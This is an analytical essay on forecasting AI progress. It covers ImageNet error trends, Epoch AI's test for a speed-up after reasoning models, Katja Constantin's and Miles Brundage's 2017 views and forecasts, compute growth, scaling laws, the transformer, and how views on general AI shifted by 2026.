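Progress on ImageNet looks more like a change in speed than a sudden jump. The winning error rates that Russakovsky and colleagues report fell by 0.13 halvings in 2011, 0.65 in 2012, 0.49 in 2013 and 0.80 in 2014. AlexNet's year, 2012, was the first of three fast years, and 2014 was the fastest. Greater effort probably explains some of this, since 24 teams entered in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 entered in 2014.

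Most of the 2013 entrants had switched to deep convolutional networks, and at least nine of them beat AlexNet's 16.4%, so the Toronto team's advantage lasted about a year. A sudden advance doesn't give its inventors a decisive lead if rivals can copy it that quickly, though a company that kept its method secret might stay ahead longer.

Epoch AI looked for both a jump and a speed-up in recent language models. For each of four measures, it compared eight trends, including a single straight line, several accelerating curves, and two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. The two lines can differ in height and slope, so they can capture a jump and a speed-up together. Epoch AI fitted each trend to the earlier data only, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

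The pair of lines did best overall on three measures: Epoch AI's general capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth measure, which Epoch AI built from the WeirdML benchmark, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training models for those conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

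This method is much stronger than judging a chart by eye or taking a rate from two contests, because a curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate. The analysis also can't isolate the cause, because within a few months developers began using more computing power to answer each question, using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and having models write out their reasoning. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and progress may not have accelerated as much elsewhere.

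For planning, the change in the rate of progress could easily matter more than the jump. At three times the old rate, two years bring six years' worth of progress. A forecaster who kept extrapolating the old trend would then be four years behind, even if no single model had been a large jump by AI Impacts' standard.

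## From benchmark trends to general AI

Constantin saw no empirical evidence that the algorithms of 2017 would lead to general AI in the near future. She argued that deep learning was a way to turn growing computing power into better scores on a wide range of narrow tasks. But it had not clearly beaten the earlier trend on language and strategy, which seemed to rely most on concepts and symbols. She also looked for data on how well systems carry what they learn from one kind of task to another, and couldn't find any.

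Constantin thought the jumps in image and speech recognition were the best evidence against her view. She also agreed with Brundage that progress so far had produced general methods for building narrow systems rather than general systems. For example, DeepMind used one learning program for all the Atari games but trained a fresh copy on each, so the copy that played Breakout well had never been trained on Pong.

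Constantin drew a conclusion about the evidence, which is a weaker claim than a forecast. She gave no date or probability, so later events can't strictly prove her wrong. That January, by contrast, Brundage forecast with 95% confidence that there would be no broadly human-level AI by the end of 2017. He named some signs to check, such as whether the leader of any major lab claimed to have built it. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored the forecast as true and called it a freebie.

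Constantin's data were also a poor guide to how soon general AI would arrive. Each chart followed a single task, so a system that was mediocre at everything but steadily learning to do more kinds of tasks would hardly have shown up. If the charts would have looked much the same whether or not general AI was close, they gave no reason to expect it either soon or late.

### More compute than Moore's law supplied

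Constantin attributed the growth in computing power to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and to rising investment in AI. Investment turned out to matter far more. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Its first version gave 3.5 months, the figure in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.

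AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is roughly 18 doublings, of which Moore's law would account for fewer than three. Specialised chips helped, but OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

If compute doubled every 3.4 months rather than every two years, the same yearly improvement implies about one-seventh as much progress per doubling. The correction for any one benchmark may be smaller, because OpenAI's 3.4-month figure is based on the largest well-known training runs in any field.

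Constantin's straight line for ImageNet also combines gains from GPUs and data with gains from new ideas. OpenAI estimates that VGG, a leading entry in the 2014 contest, used almost 20 times as much compute as AlexNet had two years earlier, and that ResNet, the 2015 winner, used about as much as VGG. Yet ResNet's error rate was 3.6%, compared with VGG's 7.3%. A better design seems to have roughly halved the error with little extra compute, though the comparison is rough because the contest scores came from several networks combined and OpenAI counted the compute for only one. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the compute it had needed.

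People drew opposite conclusions from OpenAI's compute trend. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used it to argue that near-term general AI was plausible. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, replied that the trend could equally be a reason to expect less progress. If the progress of the previous six years had taken a 300,000-fold increase in compute, each further increase would probably achieve less than people had assumed, and nobody could keep up that rate of growth for long.

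Garfinkel's argument is a good one for people who were extrapolating from the progress they had seen without knowing how much compute it had taken. It is weaker for people who think general AI needs some fixed amount of compute, perhaps about as much as a human brain uses, because compute reaches any fixed amount sooner if it grows faster.

The trend did slow down. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) considered what would happen if experiments kept growing so fast. The obvious limit was money, since the price of compute was falling several times more slowly than the largest runs were growing. The forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimated less than one doubling from 2018 to 2021, when the old rate would have given about ten. Over the whole period from 2012 to 2022, the doubling time was closer to six months, which is still about four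 times as fast as Moore's law.

### Brundage's Atari forecast

In January 2017, the best median Atari score was around 150% of the human tester's, or 250% for systems that researchers had tuned separately for each game. Brundage gave an 80% chance that it would be between 300% and 500% at the end of the year. A system called Ape-X reached 434%, which was within both that range and his riskier forecast of 400–500%.

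However, Ape-X used far more computing power and game experience than earlier systems. The best comparable result with resources close to those of 2016 was 223%, from Rainbow, which combined several recent improvements to DeepMind's method. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist whom Brundage consulted, thought the forecasts would have failed if the systems compared had used equal computing power, although there had been significant progress.

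From a baseline of 150%, Rainbow gained about 70 points and Ape-X about 280. So algorithms alone produced roughly a quarter of the year's gain in points, or a little over a third on a logarithmic scale. This split is approximate, because Ape-X also changed how its many game-playing copies shared their experience. Still, it supports Constantin's view that compute was driving much of the progress in games. It also shows that a forecaster can predict a score correctly without learning much about how fast the methods are improving.

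Brundage's other forecasts did less well. His overall Brier score, which measures forecasting error, was 0.22; always answering 50% gives 0.25. He did best when he could extrapolate from numbers and worst when he relied on a few bullish experts or on how fashionable a subject was. His forecast that speech recognition would be essentially solved failed because noise, accents and overlapping speakers still caused problems. Constantin's more cautious view of speech recognition was therefore more accurate.

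Brundage had also given a 70% chance of a really impressive result in transfer learning, which means using what a system learned on one task to help with another. Sebastian Ruder, a specialist in the subject, saw significant progress but no single achievement that most experts would agree on. The transfer learning forecast was the most relevant to general AI of Brundage's forecasts for the year, but he had no series of scores to extrapolate for it, a problem Constantin had also faced.

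### What the scaling laws added

Constantin had inferred steady returns from a few straight-line trends over time, but researchers soon began measuring the returns directly. By the end of 2017, as Brundage mentioned, a team at Baidu had found that more data brought predictable gains on many deep learning problems. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did the same for language models, using the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. They found that the loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05, so doubling compute cuts the loss by about 3% and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 11%.

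Constantin's follow-up post implied this pattern of steady returns per doubling. According to the later work, the gains continue only if the model and its training data grow together, and in 2022 a DeepMind team found that the two should grow in equal proportion. The loss also has a floor, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly, so the constant proportion applies only to the part of the loss above that floor.

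A scaling law predicts a model's loss but not which abilities the model will have at that loss. The laws therefore give much stronger support to Constantin's first step but do not fill the gap in her third.

### From translation to general language models

Constantin's second step failed first, because her translation scores could not have shown a trend. In the 2012 contest alone, the top scores ranged from about 0.4 for Arabic to 0.11 for Korean, a wider gap than any year-to-year change she was looking for.

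In June 2017, less than five months after her essay, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer. Most earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer relates every word to every other word at once, so chips can process the whole sentence in parallel. On the standard tests that Google had also used in 2016, the scores were as follows:

| Translation | Google, 2016 (the scores Constantin quoted) | Transformer, 2017 |
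|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.404 | 0.418 |
| English to German | 0.263 | 0.284 |

The gains in score were small, and Google's best French score in 2016 was 0.412, slightly higher than the one Constantin quoted. The saving in compute was much larger. Google's scores came from eight networks combined, and OpenAI based its estimate of the system's compute on 96 graphics chips running for nine days. A single transformer beat the combined networks after three and a half days on eight newer chips. A chart of BLEU scores would have shown only ordinary progress in the year of the field's most important change.

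The next step, OpenAI's GPT-2, would have looked even worse. Released in February 2019, it was a transformer trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web pages. It scored about 0.05 on translation from English to French, which is terrible. But nobody had trained it to translate, and the same network could also answer questions and summarise articles, though usually badly. By 2020 its successor, GPT-3, could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions. Constantin had wanted to measure this ability across domains, and it first appeared in systems that scored far below the best on the kind of benchmark she used.

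Within a few years, deep learning dominated translation, question answering and programming, which counts heavily against Constantin's guess that it is better suited to sights and sounds than to symbols. The guess did better if limited to convolutional networks, since her reasoning about the sensory cortex applied to them and they weren't what transformed language. But by 2020 researchers had transformers working well on images too, and if one design suits both images and text, a resemblance to the sensory cortex can't explain much.

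Constantin left open whether general AI could come from algorithms similar to those of 2017 or needed "further fundamental algorithmic advances". The transformer could count as either. It was a new design, and its parallel training made much larger language models practical. But researchers had used attention, the mechanism that relates the words, in translation since 2014, and they still trained the network by adjusting its weights step by step to reduce its errors. A specialist in January 2017 would have known each of the main ingredients. The transformer therefore looks more like an algorithm similar to those of the day, and her doubts about where those algorithms were heading look too strong. But she never defined "fundamental", and someone who counts the transformer as a fundamental advance could fairly say that she had allowed for it.

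### What Constantin kept and what she changed

When GPT-2 came out, Constantin was impressed and alarmed. Its samples read naturally when she skimmed them, but stopped making sense when she concentrated. In a made-up press release about unicorns, the animals had a single distinctive horn and then four. She concluded that the program could pass for a human to readers who weren't paying attention, and that machine learning had mastered effortless pattern recognition but generally not explicit reasoning.

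This was close to the distinction between creative and conceptual learning that she had drawn while watching Breakout. In 2017, however, she had suspected that language was hard to automate because it depended on concepts. By 2019 she classed fluent language as pattern recognition and kept only reasoning on the other side of the distinction.

Constantin made a fuller case for scepticism in April 2023, in *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*. She expected general AI that pursues goals of its own to take more than ten years. She thought it would need a model of the world, an understanding of cause and effect, and goals that survive a change in its concepts, and she doubted that current research would supply them. One of her examples was a chess engine that learns the game in one format and can't transfer its knowledge to another. A reader on LessWrong objected that it's easy to connect a chess network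 to a vision network and have it play from pictures of the board. Another replied that this only joins two systems with translation code, and that the chess engine still can't read images. The second reader was right about transfer, though joining specialised parts might be a practical way to build a broad system.

Thirteen months later, Constantin (2024) wrote in *Rethinking AI*, an essay on her newsletter *Rough Diamonds*, that she no longer stood by the 2023 post. She withdrew its main argument and now thought the industry would probably, sooner or later, create "bona fide 'minds'", as intelligent as humans in every sense.

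Her reasons were mainly about funding, not benchmarks. She had assumed that nobody would pay for unfashionable or expensive research, such as training robots with AI, and then saw the robotics company Figure AI raise $675 million. She decided she had ignored selection: individual people may be lazy or narrow-minded, but a large enough prize favours the groups that aren't. She still believed that "blind" scaling had limits, but she was now more confident that someone with a credible alternative would get the money to try it. In 2017 she had mentioned rising investment only in passing, as a reason for growing compute, but by 2024 it was central to her view.

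She still had two doubts. She thought that agency involved something special that she didn't fully understand and that no current model had. She also thought that mastering the physical world requires experiments in it, so a model trained only on existing digital data would not invent molecular nanotechnology. She offered to bet that no drug would enter clinical trials without some kind of laboratory test before animal testing, a much more precise claim than any she had made about general AI in 2017.

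Constantin's later posts are more about using language models than forecasting them. In *LLM Applications I Want To See*, she complained that people concentrate on general-purpose performance and neglect useful or fun applications. *I Vibecoded a Dispute Resolution App* (September 2025) describes how she built her first web app with a lot of help from Anthropic's Claude.

### General models in 2026

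By early 2026 some people were saying that general AI had already arrived. In January the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the novelist Robin Sloan, who argued that AlexNet, AlphaGo and the other landmark systems had each been trained for a particular purpose, whereas language models had turned out to be general. Brundage and Constantin had made the same distinction between special-purpose and general systems, but Sloan moved language models from the first group to the second.

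GPT-2 had a kind of breadth, but breadth alone doesn't make a system good enough to do the work. Reliability on long tasks came later. In February Willison quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". General models had become strong at mathematics a little earlier. In July 2025 a language model from OpenAI and another from Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Constantin had suspected that the methods of 2017 could not do this kind of work with symbols and principles.

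According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, many experts doubted short timelines in 2025, then suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026. While expert opinion shifted, 80,000 Hours saw AI becoming more useful "gradually but relentlessly". That is hard to reconcile with Karpathy's account of coding agents, unless a gradual rise in reliability can make a tool suddenly worth using.
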